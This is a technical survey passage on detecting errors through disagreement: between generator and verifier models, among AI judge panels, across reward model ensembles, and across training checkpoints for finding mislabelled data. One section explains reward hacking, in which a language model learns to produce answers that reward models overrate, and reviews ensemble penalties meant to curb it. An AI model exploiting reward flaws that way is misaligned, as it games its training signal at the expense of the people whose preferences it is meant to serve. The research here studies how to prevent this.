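Gorbett and Jana tested seven models, ranging from 270 million to 8 billion weights, in pairs. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, cross-model perplexity had an average AUROC of 0.73 over 15 pairs, compared with 0.59 for the generator's own entropy. The next table covers only pairs in which the verifier's accuracy exceeded the generator's by more than five percentage points, because they compared all the methods on those pairs.

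| Score | MMLU | TriviaQA with a passage to read | TriviaQA from memory | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generator's own entropy | 0.59 | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.58 |
| Cross-model perplexity | 0.75 | 0.68 | 0.76 | 0.62 |
| Cross-model entropy | 0.63 | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.62 |
| Semantic entropy, ten samples from the generator | 0.61 | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.73 |
| Comparing the two models' final answers | 0.76 | 0.78 | 0.79 | 0.90 |

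Cross-model perplexity was clearly better than the generator's entropy on MMLU, slightly better on GSM8K, and worse on both versions of TriviaQA. Asking the verifier directly whether the answer was correct worked poorly, with an AUROC of 0.51 to 0.53 on MMLU and both versions of TriviaQA, and 0.60 on GSM8K.

The most striking failure was on TriviaQA with passages, where cross-model perplexity scored 0.42, worse than guessing, when Qwen2.5 7B checked Mistral 7B. Mistral's own entropy scored 0.85. The two models were almost equally accurate, and Gorbett and Jana suggest that they had the same gaps in knowledge. But Mistral's perplexity on its own answers scored even lower, at 0.30, while Qwen's cross-model entropy scored 0.77. The wording of the answers may therefore be part of the cause, since perplexity also rises when a correct answer uses unexpected words.

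### Having the verifier answer for itself

Comparing the two models' final answers did better on average than either one-pass score in all four tests. However, the verifier has to write an answer, which can take hundreds of tokens of reasoning on GSM8K. On MMLU, where an answer is one letter, writing it takes little more computation than reading it, but the advantage over perplexity was tiny.

The advantage was largest on GSM8K, where the generator writes out its working. A single wrong step in a long answer may barely change perplexity. If 199 tokens each have a probability of 0.9 and one has 0.001, perplexity is 1.15, compared with 1.11 if all 200 have a probability of 0.9. But this does not seem to explain why perplexity does badly on GSM8K, because when Gorbett and Jana scored only the tokens of the final number, average AUROC fell from 0.66 to 0.62 on the eight pairs they tested.

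A more likely explanation is that the verifier has already read the generator's reasoning when it reaches the final number. If the solution says that 7 × 8 is 54 and then adds 10, 64 follows from those steps, although the correct answer is 66. A verifier that solves the problem separately isn't influenced by the mistake.

### Does the verifier have to be stronger?

A verifier may expose errors simply because it is the better model. The comparison of final answers gives each answer one of two scores, so its AUROC is

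½(1 + a − b),

where a is the chance that the models agree when the generator is right, and b is the chance that they agree when it is wrong. If the verifier were always right, a would be 1 and b would be 0, making AUROC 1. Its answers would be an answer key.

Some of the best results come from comparing a weak model's answers with those of a much stronger one. On GSM8K, Qwen2.5 7B was right 90% of the time and a Llama model with a billion weights 37% of the time. Disagreement between their final answers detected Llama's errors with an AUROC of 0.985, but an operator who has already paid for Qwen's answers would do better to use them. Having a strong model read the weaker model's answers makes more sense when having it write its own is expensive, because the operator can ask it to answer only the flagged questions.

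Pairs of models with similar accuracy are a better test of whether disagreement adds information. On GSM8K, OLMo 3 7B was right 84% of the time. Comparing its answers with Qwen's detected its errors with an AUROC of 0.92, against 0.88 for its own semantic entropy. Mistral 7B was right 54% of the time and Llama 3 8B 61%. Comparing their answers detected Mistral's errors with an AUROC of 0.82, against 0.83 for Mistral's semantic entropy. A similarly accurate model can therefore add information, but comparing answers with it doesn't always detect errors better than sampling one model repeatedly.

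Gorbett and Jana conclude that whether cross-model perplexity works better with a stronger verifier depends on the task. On TriviaQA with passages, AUROC rose with the verifier's lead in accuracy over the generator (a correlation of 0.63), probably because the verifier needs information that the generator lacks. On GSM8K they found no significant trend. On MMLU the correlation was only 0.12, and the best AUROC, 0.90, came from two models of similar size, OLMo and Qwen, so they infer that different training matters more on that task than a stronger verifier.

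The MMLU evidence is weaker than it looks. Qwen was 15 points more accurate than OLMo, despite their similar size. The correlation also leaves out the two pairs with almost equal accuracy, in which cross-model perplexity scored only 0.58. Including them raises the correlation to 0.32, but with 15 pairs that could still be chance. In one of the two omitted pairs, the generator's own entropy scored 0.72, so using the second model worked less well than using the generator alone.

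Gorbett and Jana never used a verifier less accurate than the generator, but Hamidieh and colleagues tested helper models smaller than the model being checked. On TriviaQA, a model less than half the size of Mistral 7B improved the detection of Mistral's errors. Models with 7 to 9 billion weights also helped to flag the errors of Qwen2.5 32B. Since these smaller models had less knowledge overall, they must have helped partly because they made different mistakes.

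Comparing a model's answers with those of less accurate models can also flag correct answers as wrong. Llama 3.1 8B was the most accurate of the five models on GSM8K, and there cross-model spread lowered its AUROC from 0.73 to 0.63. It raised the AUROC of the two least accurate models, Mistral and Gemma. Accuracy doesn't explain every case, because Llama's AUROC also fell, from 0.81 to 0.71, on a set of search-engine questions that two of the other models answered more accurately.

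In a more recent study, *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) asked GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash for past stock-market closing values, basketball scores and lottery numbers. Gemini was more accurate on all three. The table shows how often each model was right on questions where their answers differed and one was correct.

| Topic | Share of all questions | GPT 5.4 right | Gemini 3 Flash right |
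|---|---|---|---|
| Stock market | 15.0% | 24.9% | 75.1% |
| Basketball | 37.1% | 6.6% | 93.4% |
| Lottery | 16.5% | 13.2% | 86.8% |

In these basketball disputes, disagreement is strong evidence against GPT's answer and weak evidence against Gemini's, but the disagreement score would be the same for both. An operator who releases the stronger model's answers therefore needs a higher threshold than one who releases the weaker model's, or a score that gives the weaker model less weight. But GPT was right often enough in the stock-market disputes that ignoring it would mean missing some of Gemini's errors.

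### When to call the second model

Xue and colleagues try to save money by calling the verifier only for some questions. They first tested whether a better formula for self-consistency would make a verifier unnecessary, by training a neural network on graded answers to predict errors from the similarities among a model's samples. Existing formulas, including semantic entropy, came close to the network's AUROC, so a better formula could add little. Giving the network the verifier's samples as well raised its AUROC, even when the verifier was weaker than the model under test.

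Their system first measures the within-model spread. It releases the answer if the spread is below a lower threshold and flags it if the spread is above an upper one. If the spread falls between the two, the system samples the verifier and flags the answer if the cross-model spread is high. The researchers tested 20 pairs of models on three sets of factual questions. They chose the thresholds using 400 graded questions, so setting up the system still requires an answer key.

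With Llama 3 70B as the verifier, checking every question raised AUROC by 0.07 to 0.10 on average. Depending on the data set, checking 52% to 63% of the questions gave 80% of that gain, and checking 72% to 87% gave 95% of it. A weaker verifier worked best when it checked an intermediate share of the questions, because using it too often replaced good judgments with worse ones.

Hamidieh and colleagues object that this rule accepts a model's most consistent answers without checking them against other models, even though they found the other models' answers most informative in those cases. In the song question, for example, if Llama had named Brooks ten times instead of nine, its within-model spread would have been zero, and the system would have released the answer without consulting Mixtral.

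The two results are compatible. In Xue and colleagues' tests, the last 13% to 28% of the verifier calls, made on the most and least consistent answers, added only 5% of the gain. Skipping those calls is sensible if all errors are equally harmful and verifier calls are expensive. But Hamidieh and colleagues' results show that a second model can help separate right from wrong even among the most consistent answers, where errors will get through if nothing checks them. An operator most worried about confident errors could save money by skipping only the least consistent answers, which the system will flag anyway.

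### Current commercial models

Most of these tests used models that are small or more than a year old. In *CUSP*, Yu, Garcia and colleagues (2026) tested six newer commercial models, including Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Terra, on 600 questions that combine text and images. They formed every possible ensemble of three and sampled ten answers from each member. They then used a language model to group the answers by meaning, and took the ensemble's answer from the group with the largest average share across the three members.

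Yu and colleagues then split the entropy of the averaged shares in the usual way, into the members' average entropy and their mutual information. They scaled the total entropy and the mutual information from 0 to 1. For the commercial models, mutual information was the better sign of a wrong answer, with an average AUROC of 0.819. For ensembles of small open models with 1 to 4 billion weights, the total entropy was better, at 0.764.

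The result for commercial models differs from most tests on image classifiers, where mutual information did worse than the total, possibly because each commercial model mostly repeats one answer. Variation within a model then contains little information, and disagreement between models contains more. The models also come from six different developers, unlike an ensemble made by retraining one network.

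These figures measure errors in the ensemble's answer, not in any one model's. The ensembles were 5.6 to 13.0 percentage points more accurate than their average member, depending on the group of models.

Disagreement was a much weaker sign of error in a system where three models extracted evidence from images over several rounds and a central system used that evidence to reach an answer. The total uncertainty of the three models detected the system's wrong answers with an AUROC of only 0.619.

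## Disagreement among AI judges as a sign of an unreliable grade

Developers often use one language model to grade another's work, because people can't read millions of outputs. The grading model, or judge, may pick the better of two answers or score a single answer. When several judges disagree, the grade is doubtful, but the answer may be fine. If five judges all fail an essay, the essay is probably bad and the grade is probably sound. If they split 3–2 over which of two summaries is better, both summaries may be excellent, but the verdict could easily have gone the other way.

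### Collecting the verdicts

Several models grade the same item, or one model grades it several times with different prompts, and no judge sees another's verdict. A program then measures the disagreement, using the vote split for choices or the variance for numerical grades, and flags grades with high disagreement for review by a person or a stronger judge. *Vibe Coding on Trial* (2026) applies the strictest rule, accepting only unanimous verdicts, to database queries written by language models.

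A single judge can also disagree with itself. In *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026), two judges each compared 80 pairs of answers ten times, with nothing changed between runs. One gave the same verdict all ten times for about 80% of the pairs, and the other for 92.5%.

Many judges also favour whichever answer comes first or second. Swapping the answers exposes this, because a consistent judge should still prefer the same one. *LLMAdBench* (2026), which compares chatbot responses that contain advertising, reports that eight judges changed their verdicts after a swap 31% of the time on average, and that even the most stable judge did so 24% of the time.

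In *SCOPE*, Badshah, Emami and Sajjad (2026) measure a judge's uncertainty by showing it two answers in both orders. They average the probabilities that the judge gives to the same answer in the two orders, then take the entropy of the average. If a judge gives 90% to whichever answer comes first, each verdict looks confident, but the average for each answer is 50%, so the entropy is 0.693, the maximum for two options.

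In tests of four judges on three collections of human preferences, averaging each judge's probabilities across the two answer orders raised AUROC for detecting wrong verdicts in all 12 combinations, compared with using the top probability from a single order. The gains ranged from 0.001 to 0.073 and averaged only about 0.025. Averaging also corrected some verdicts, which changed the set of errors left to detect. A simpler score that recorded only whether the two verdicts matched never beat the single-order probability.

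The swap doubles the number of judging calls. *Will the Judge Flip?* (2026) tests a probe meant to avoid this, which reads a judge's internal activity just before its first verdict. For all four judges tested, the probe predicted which verdicts would change better than a baseline that didn't use internal activity.

### Passing doubtful comparisons to stronger judges

*Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024) gives operators a way to guarantee that people would agree with, say, 90% of the accepted verdicts. The method combines a prompt ensemble with a set of comparisons that people have already judged.

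Their ensemble consists of five "simulated annotators". Each is the same model with a different prompt, which contains five example comparisons and one human annotator's preferences. The program averages the probabilities that the five assign to each option, and the larger average is the judge's confidence. With GPT-4 Turbo as the judge, this method's AUROC was 0.723 on chatbot answers and 0.755 on summaries, compared with 0.642 and 0.731 for the probability from one prompt without examples. Imitating real people explains only part of the improvement. When the researchers replaced the preferences in the examples with random ones, AUROC was still 0.705 on chatbot answers, though only 0.734 on summaries.

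To choose a confidence threshold, the program starts near 100% and gradually lowers it, checking the verdicts against human-judged comparisons. At each step it counts how often the accepted verdicts differ from people's, then calculates an upper limit on the true rate to allow for chance variation in the sample. The 90% upper limit is about 9.1% if 5 of 100 accepted verdicts are wrong, and about 7.6% if 10 of 200 are wrong. The program stops before the limit exceeds the operator's maximum error rate.

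A cheap model judges first. If its confidence is below its threshold, the comparison goes to a stronger model with its own threshold. If no judge is confident enough, the system withholds a verdict. Jung and colleagues used Mistral 7B, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 Turbo in that order. They repeated each test 1,000 times with different random splits of the data, using 500 human-judged comparisons to set the thresholds. They designed the method to meet the target in at least 90% of runs. The table compares it with GPT-4 alone, with a threshold set by assuming the model's stated probability is accurate.

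| Test | Method | Coverage | Runs that met the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, 90% agreement | GPT-4, uncalibrated threshold | 89.6% | 42.0% |
| Summaries, 90% agreement | Three judges in turn | 55.7% | 90.8% |
| Chatbot answers, 85% agreement | GPT-4, uncalibrated threshold | 95.2% | 0.1% |
| Chatbot answers, 85% agreement | Three judges in turn | 63.2% | 91.0% |

On the chatbot answers, only 17.5% of the accepted verdicts came from GPT-4. The guarantee comes from the calibration, so it would hold even with a poor confidence score, but the system would withhold more verdicts. Using five simulated annotators instead of one raised coverage on the chatbot answers from 60.9% to 63.2% but cost more than four times as much.

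The guarantee applies to the accepted verdicts as a group, so it doesn't rule out a confident error on any one item. It also assumes that future comparisons resemble the ones used for calibration. When Jung and colleagues calibrated on answers from one set of chatbots and tested on answers from others, the method still met its target in more than 90% of runs.

### Whether a split predicts a wrong verdict

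Researchers first promoted panels of different models as a way to get better grades. In *Replacing Judges with Juries*, Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues (2024) pooled the verdicts of three small models from different companies and measured their agreement with human graders using Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for the agreement expected by chance and 1 for perfect agreement. On one set of factual questions, the panel scored 0.763 to GPT-4's 0.627, and cost about a seventh as much. Some of the gap came from the prompt, since telling GPT-4 not to overthink raised its kappa to 0.725.

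Later studies test whether disagreement among judges predicts error. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence implied another, contradicted it or did neither. The sentence pairs came from ChaosNLI, where 100 people labelled each pair, and Kohli treated the most common human label as correct. The majority answer was right 90.9% of the time when all nine judges agreed and 63.1% of the time when at least one dissented.

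Those figures imply that flagging every split verdict would catch about 90% of the panel's errors but also flag 60% of its correct verdicts, which works out to an AUROC of 0.65. A score that distinguishes 8–1 votes from 5–4 votes might do better.

The contrast was larger in *AURA-Eval* (2026), which examines how AI agents handle risky situations. All five judges agreed on 86 of 243 samples, and they matched the reference label on 84 of those. On the 140 samples where a majority agreed but not all five, individual judges matched the reference label 44% to 61% of the time.

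*Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (Ba, Mancenido and Pan, 2026) compares several scores on five benchmarks. The table gives their AUROC for detecting wrong majority verdicts. SCUR is the researchers' own method.

| Benchmark | Judges | Majority wrong | Vote entropy | Predictive entropy | SCUR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena, user preferences | 17 | 34% | 0.625 | 0.674 | 0.696 |
| HaluEval, invented facts | 6 | 19% | 0.667 | 0.728 | 0.732 |
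| MMLU, multiple-choice questions | 17 | 23% | 0.744 | 0.787 | 0.794 |
| LLMBar, following instructions | 5 | 37% | 0.585 | 0.623 | 0.654 |
| LLMEval², prompts of several kinds | 5 | 21% | 0.523 | 0.553 | 0.632 |

Vote entropy was a weak signal except on MMLU, where every question has a definite answer. Predictive entropy, which includes the judges' confidence, did better on all five benchmarks. The LLMEval² figures are unreliable because each test had only 40 items.

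SCUR fits a statistical model that predicts each judge's verdict from the other judges' verdicts. It combines three warning signs: an evenly balanced prediction, a judge whose confidence doesn't match its prediction, and a verdict that would probably move if someone swapped the answers or changed the grading instructions. The program converts each sign into a percentile between 0 and 1, using ungraded items for comparison, and calculates

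SCUR = 1 − [(1 − z₁)(1 − z₂)(1 − z₃)]^(1/3).

Percentiles of 0.84, 0.78 and 0.75 give a score of 0.79. Two of the benchmarks had no swapped or reworded versions, so only the first two signs were available there. On Chatbot Arena, keeping the half of the verdicts with the lowest SCUR reduced the error rate from 34% to 19.5%. Using vote entropy instead reduced it to 25.2%.

SCUR also separated right verdicts from wrong ones better than the other scores did when at least 80% of the judges agreed. In one case, all the judges chose the wrong chatbot answer, but SCUR was 0.967 because the estimated sensitivity to changes was unusually high. Testing a verdict under different conditions can therefore provide evidence that a vote count does not.

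Unanimity can also be misleading. *The Judge Knows When It Knows* (2026) asked panels to predict the results of A/B tests, in which a company shows different versions of a product to different users. None of the 31 unanimous predictions changed in a second run. But the paper concludes that, on new tests, consensus was not evidence that a prediction was right.

### How many votes a panel is worth

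Nine judges provide less evidence than nine independent votes if they tend to be wrong on the same items. Record each judge's error as 1 for a wrong verdict and 0 for a right one. Let v be the variance of one judge's errors, and r the average correlation between two judges' errors. The variance of the average error of n judges is

v × (1 + (n − 1)r) / n.

For m independent judges it would be v/m. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of votes:

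m = n / (1 + (n − 1)r).

With nine judges and an average correlation of r = 0.5 between them, the effective number of independent judges is 9/5, or 1.8. Adding more judges with the same correlation can't raise it above 1/r, which is 2 here.

*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) applies the formula to judges that compare pairs of answers. *SynthAVE* (2026) applies it to a panel that checks product labels for online shopping.

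| Panel | Judges | Average error correlation | Effective votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kohli, sentence pairs | 9 | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| Hossain and colleagues, small open models with two prompts each | 10 | 0.21 | 3.5 |
| Hossain and colleagues, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 3 | 0.56 | 1.4 |
| *SynthAVE*, several models and prompts | 21 | 0.36 | 2.6 |

The effective number shows that a large panel's unanimity is much weaker evidence than its size suggests. If Kohli's judges had erred independently, about 0.02% of their unanimous verdicts would have been wrong, but 9.1% were. The effective number also shows when extra judges add little. Five of Kohli's judges provided 1.96 effective votes on average, compared with 2.18 for all nine.

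The number of effective votes doesn't predict how accurate the majority will be, as Hossain and colleagues point out. *SynthAVE*'s panel had 2.6 effective votes and beat every individual judge, while Kohli's panel had 2.2 and was only 0.2 percentage points more accurate than its best judge.

The effective number of votes also doesn't show how well disagreement will flag errors. For example, two panels of nine judges could give yes-or-no verdicts, with every judge wrong 27.5% of the time. In the first panel, the judges err independently, with a 5% chance of error on the easy half of the items and a 50% chance on the hard half. In the second, all nine copy a single verdict on a random quarter of the items and err independently on the rest. Both panels have an error correlation of about 0.25 and 3.0 effective votes, but only 0.3% of the first panel's unanimous verdicts are wrong, compared with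 24% of the second's.

When a panel's errors are correlated because some items are harder, those items also split the judges, so disagreement is a good sign of an error. Disagreement can't reveal errors that are correlated because the judges make the same mistakes. Kohli estimates that, for one panel, shared difficulty explains only 7% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and that of independent judges. The estimate uses disagreement among people to measure difficulty, so it may miss items that are hard only for language models.

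A panel can have a higher effective number of votes and still be less reliable. Hossain and colleagues found that when errors were concentrated in a subgroup of judges, the average correlation among judges could fall while majority verdicts got worse. The effective number also depends on what counts as an error. In *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, Li, Yu and Li (2026) scored each verdict as right or wrong and calculated that 32 judges were worth about two effective votes. When they instead measured how closely the judges' vote shares matched those of human annotators, the panel was worth between 2.3 and 3.8 randomly drawn human labels, depending on the task.

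Measuring how correlated the judges' errors are requires items with known answers, so an operator can't calculate the effective number of independent judges from votes alone. An operator who has such items learns more by checking directly how often unanimous verdicts are wrong and how often split verdicts are.

### Penalising disagreement between reward models

A reward model is a judge that scores a language model's answers during training. Developers train the reward model to predict human preferences, then adjust the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. If the reward model overrates certain answers, the language model may learn to produce them even though people wouldn't like them, which is a form of reward hacking.

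*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) compares three ways to combine the scores from an ensemble of reward models: taking the average, taking the lowest score, and lowering the average when the scores vary. Suppose three reward models score one answer 9, 8 and 1, and all score another answer 5. The first answer has the higher average, 6 against 5. The second ranks higher under the other two methods, because the first answer's lowest score is 1, and subtracting a tenth of the variance (12.7) reduces its average to 4.7.

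The study used a larger reward model in place of human judgment. When a program generated many answers and picked the one with the highest score, neither cautious method led to overoptimization, in which the ensemble's scores keep rising while true quality falls. Plain averaging led to overoptimization when a quarter of the training labels were wrong. When the scores were used to train a language model, the cautious methods reduced overoptimization, but eliminating it also required a small penalty for moving away from the original model.

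Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, found that ensembles were more robust when their members had been pretrained separately rather than only fine-tuned separately. Even these ensembles didn't eliminate reward hacking, because all the members shared some flaws. An answer that every member overrates by the same amount has a high average score and no variance, so it escapes a penalty for disagreement. This problem is worse in training than in ordinary grading, because training searches for answers with high scores.

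In an earlier experiment, described in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026), Gleave and Irving found that disagreement among reward models was only weakly related to the models' errors. They attributed this partly to the models being similar, since all had started from the same language model.

Later work mostly tried to make the method use less compute or to explain it better. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) attaches three heads to one network and reports results similar to those of three full reward models. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) lowers a reward model's score by an uncertainty estimate designed to be high for unusual answers.

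Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, show that the 2023 methods are all special cases or approximations of one formula:

adjusted score = −β ln(average of e^(−score/β)).

When β is very large, the formula gives the average score, and when β is close to zero, it gives the lowest. In between, the result is roughly the average minus a penalty equal to the variance divided by 2β. With β = 5, the answer that scored 9, 8 and 1 gets 4.6. The formula makes clear how cautious each method is, but it doesn't correct for flaws the judges share.

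### When human graders also disagree

A split between judges may reflect an unclear standard rather than a mistake. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) used panels of three models as judges for two tasks. In the first, the judges checked whether a review had found an error deliberately inserted into a scientific paper. They had a record of the error, and the correlation between their verdicts was at least 0.90. In the second, they decided whether other criticisms in the reviews were valid. They had no answer key, and the correlation was only 0.32 to 0.58. A disagreement threshold that works for the first task would probably flag far more verdicts in the second.

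People also disagree more about the items on which AI judges are uncertain. In Jung and colleagues' test on chatbot answers, an average of 90% of human annotators chose the majority preference on the comparisons that the system accepted, compared with 82% on those it withheld. On Kohli's sentence pairs, the spread of the judges' votes correlated at 0.30 with the spread of the human labels.

If 60% of people say that one sentence implies another and 40% say that it doesn't, a panel of AI judges that splits 3–2 matches human opinion exactly. Asking one more person would produce a verdict but wouldn't settle the question. *Decomposing LLM-Judge Uncertainty to Target Expert Labels* (Lail, 2026) therefore splits the uncertainty about the next human label into an aleatoric part, which comes from disagreement among people, and an epistemic part, which comes from the system's lack of information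 about their opinions.

Lail asks a judge to predict the distribution of human labels and counts its prediction as a certain number of real labels. Suppose a prediction of 50/50 counts as five labels. If the system has no human labels, the total entropy is 0.693, of which 0.090 is ignorance about people's opinions. If it also has 100 human labels, split evenly, the total is still 0.693, but ignorance accounts for only 0.005. A system that ranked items by total entropy would treat the two cases alike, although asking more people would be much more useful in the first.

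Lail tested this on 3,113 ChaosNLI items, each of which already had between zero and ten human labels. Sending the 10% of items with the highest ignorance to human annotators removed 15.0 units of error, compared with 8.2 when items were chosen by total entropy. But choosing the items with the fewest labels removed 14.3. The method gave the judge's predictions almost equal weight on every item, so most of the differences in ignorance came from the number of labels.

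AI judges can also agree where people don't. *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026) compares 26 language models with three human examiners on essays from the Thai bar exam. On the contested essays, one examiner gave scores of 1 to 2 and the other two gave 6 to 8. Even the model closest to the low-scoring examiner didn't consistently score in the 1 to 2 range. A panel of these models could therefore have agreed on a grade that qualified examiners disputed.

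The grading scale can also create false agreement. In *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (2026), three judges unanimously passed 45 proofs that human graders had failed. The human graders had given 32 of these a 4 or 5, but the judges could choose only 0, 1, 6 or 7, and a 6 counted as a pass. When a stronger model regraded 40 disputed proofs without seeing the earlier grades, it agreed with the judges on 18, so some of the judges' disputed grades may not have been clear mistakes.

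Han and Kim (2026), in *Agreement Without Alignment*, tested rewriting as a remedy for unclear grading instructions, using five judges on three collections of human-graded text. A program found the parts of the instructions that caused the most disagreement, and a language model rewrote them. This made the judges agree with one another more than rewriting arbitrary parts did, but it didn't bring them closer to the human graders. An operator who revises the instructions this way may therefore see fewer flags without reducing the number of bad grades.

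## Disagreement across training checkpoints

Most ensembles need extra training, extra models or repeated sampling. An ensemble can also be built from the checkpoints of a single training run, which developers routinely save so that they can resume after a crash. The weights keep changing during training, so each checkpoint is a different version of the network. Using checkpoints requires no extra training, but they take up storage and each one needs its own pass to answer a question.

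For a training example, a program can compare each checkpoint's prediction with the label and pick out labels that are probably wrong. A new input has no label, so the program can only compare the checkpoints' answers with one another and treat late or frequent changes as a sign that the final answer is wrong.

### Following one training example

In *An Empirical Study of Example Forgetting during Deep Neural Network Learning*, Toneva, Sordoni and colleagues (2018) counted forgetting events, which occur when a network misclassifies an example it had classified correctly the previous time the example came up. Over five runs, networks learned and never forgot 91.7% of a set of handwritten digits, compared with 31.3% of CIFAR-10. When the researchers changed 20% of the CIFAR-10 labels at random, the most forgotten examples were mislabelled ones, and the network forgot every mislabelled example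 it had learned.

In *Dataset Cartography* (2020), Swayamdipta, Schwartz and colleagues record the probability the network gives to an example's label after each epoch (one pass through the training data). They calculate the mean and the standard deviation, or spread, of these probabilities.

*Identifying Mislabeled Data using the Area Under the Margin Ranking* (Pleiss, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) averages each example's margin over the training epochs. The margin is the network's raw score, before the softmax, for the given label minus its highest raw score for any other class. Suppose someone has labelled a picture of a bird "dog". Training on that picture raises its score for "dog", but training on the correctly labelled birds raises its score for "bird", so the margin stays negative for much of the run.

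The table shows all three measures for invented examples with two classes and four epochs. With two classes, the margin is ln(p / (1 − p)), where p is the probability of the given label.

| Probability of the given label | Mean | Spread | Forgetting events | Average margin | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 | 0.90 | 0 | 0 | 2.20 | Easy, with the right label |
| 0.2, 0.9, 0.4, 0.8 | 0.58 | 0.29 | 1 | 0.45 | Hard or ambiguous |
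| 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.10 | 0 | 0 | −2.20 | Wrong label |

The checkpoints in the last row all agree on an answer that differs from the label, so a score that ignored the label would treat this example just like the easy one. Counting forgetting events has the same problem, because the count is zero both for examples the network never learned and for those it learned and never forgot. Toneva and colleagues therefore rank the examples the network never learned above all the others.

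Real mislabelled examples often look like the last row. *On Revisiting Entropy for Identifying Mislabeled Images* (2026) found that predictions for mislabelled images mostly contradicted the given label throughout training, while predictions for hard but correctly labelled images went back and forth. Entropy alone couldn't reliably separate the two groups. In one example from Swayamdipta and colleagues, a sentence contrasts Amy's meticulous handwriting with Cynthia's sloppy handwriting, and the network has to choose who was careless. The example was mislabelled "Amy", and the network's probability for that label stayed low.

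Examples with a high spread are often worth keeping. Swayamdipta and colleagues trained a language model on only the third of a data set's examples that had the highest spread. It scored 87.6% on a separately collected test, compared with 86.0% after training on the full data set. On questions from the original source, it scored 78.7%, compared with 79.7% after full training.

### Choosing which labels to check

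A low average margin suggests that a label is wrong, but the right threshold depends on the data set. To set it without knowing which labels are wrong, Pleiss and colleagues deliberately mislabel some examples. They move these into a made-up extra class, so the network can learn their labels only by memorising them. With 45,000 CIFAR-10 pictures in ten real classes, they move about 4,090 into an eleventh. The program sets the threshold so that 99% of these deliberate errors have an average margin below it, and flags every other example below it. A second run, with different deliberate errors, checks the examples that were mislabelled in the first.

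When 40% of the CIFAR-10 labels were wrong, a network trained on all the examples had an error rate of 43.3% on new pictures. Removing the flagged examples before training reduced this to 12.5%, close to the 9.7% for a network trained only on the correctly labelled examples. On CIFAR-100 without added label errors, removing 13% of the pictures lowered the error rate by 1.2 percentage points. Some of the removed pictures may have been confusing rather than mislabelled.

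*Benchmarking noisy label detection methods* (Pickler, Kamassury and Silva, 2025) compared many such scores on image and tabular data. It measured the share of wrong labels that would remain if a reviewer checked the most suspicious examples, up to the total number of wrong labels. For example, if 1,000 of 10,000 labels are wrong and the 1,000 most suspicious examples include 800 of them, 20% of the wrong labels remain.

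No score was best in every test. The most reliable one was computed by averaging the probabilities over all epochs and then taking the margin from the logarithms of the averages. The order matters because a single extreme epoch can dominate an average of margins. If the label's probability is 0.7 in three epochs and 0.01 in a fourth, the average margin is −0.51, which suggests an error. Averaging the probabilities first gives 0.53 for the label and a margin of +0.11.

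Tests with artificial errors make finding wrong labels look easier than it is. *Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model* (2026) reports an AUROC of about 0.99 for finding labels switched at random, but 0.90 to 0.97 for finding human labellers' mistakes. People tend to confuse classes that look alike, and a network may confuse them too. These results came from one saved model, so a record of the whole training run isn't always necessary.

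### Memorised labels and rare examples

A large network eventually memorises wrong labels, and its later checkpoints then agree with those labels. If the network gives a wrong label a probability of 0.1 for four epochs and 0.99 for the next 16, the mean is 0.81 and the example looks easy. Pleiss and colleagues therefore stop recording before the first reduction in the learning rate (the size of each change to the weights), which is when networks begin to settle. *Early Stopping Against Label Noise Without Validation Data* (2025) reports that a network starts to forget much more of its training data when it starts to fit mislabelled examples, which is another warning sign.

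A network can't memorise an example it never trained on, so another solution is to split the data into parts and score each part with a network trained on the others. This requires several training runs, and Pickler and colleagues found that it didn't consistently improve detection.

Rare examples are a harder problem. The margin of a correctly labelled photograph of a tapir in a collection full of pigs can stay low because, as with a mislabelled pig, little of the other data supports its label. When 40% of the CIFAR-100 labels were wrong, up to 40% of the correctly labelled pictures had negative average margins. Deleting everything with a negative margin would remove many of the examples a network needs to learn unusual cases.

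*Characterizing Datapoints via Second-Split Forgetting* (2022) describes a way to tell rare examples from mislabelled ones. The method trains a network on half of the data, then on the other half alone, and records how soon the network forgets each example from the first half. The network forgets mislabelled examples sooner than rare ones because the new data contradicts them.

The scores also depend partly on the training run. Daga and Ramu (2026), in *Not All Forgetting Is Equal*, fine-tuned two kinds of pretrained image classifier on retinal scans and bird photographs, and estimated how fast each network forgot each picture. Between runs that differed only in their random choices, the rank correlation of these rates was 0.37 to 0.59. On the retinal scans, it was 0.45 and 0.59 between runs of the same architecture, but 0.30 between the two architectures. Choosing which data to delete from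 a single run therefore depends partly on chance. Averaging over several runs should help, because Toneva and colleagues found a correlation of 0.89 between the forgetting counts of single runs, and 0.98 between totals over five runs.

### Flagging answers to new inputs

Rabanser, Thudi and colleagues (2022), in *Selective Classification Via Neural Network Training Dynamics*, use checkpoints to decide which answers to withhold. The final network supplies the answer, and the program checks which earlier checkpoints gave a different one. Disagreement early in training is normal, so late disagreement counts for more. In a later version of the score,

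score = Σ (t/T)^k × a_t,

where T is the number of checkpoints, a_t is 1 if checkpoint t disagrees with the final answer and 0 if it agrees, and a larger k puts more weight on late disagreement.

Suppose a network has five checkpoints and its final answer is "pig". If the checkpoints answered horse, horse, pig, pig, pig, the score with k = 1 is 0.2 + 0.4 = 0.6. If they answered pig, pig, horse, horse, pig, the score is 0.6 + 0.8 = 1.4. An ordinary vote split would be 0.4 in both cases. The 2022 version averages the weights of the disagreeing checkpoints instead of adding them, so it mainly measures how late the disagreements come rather than how many there are.

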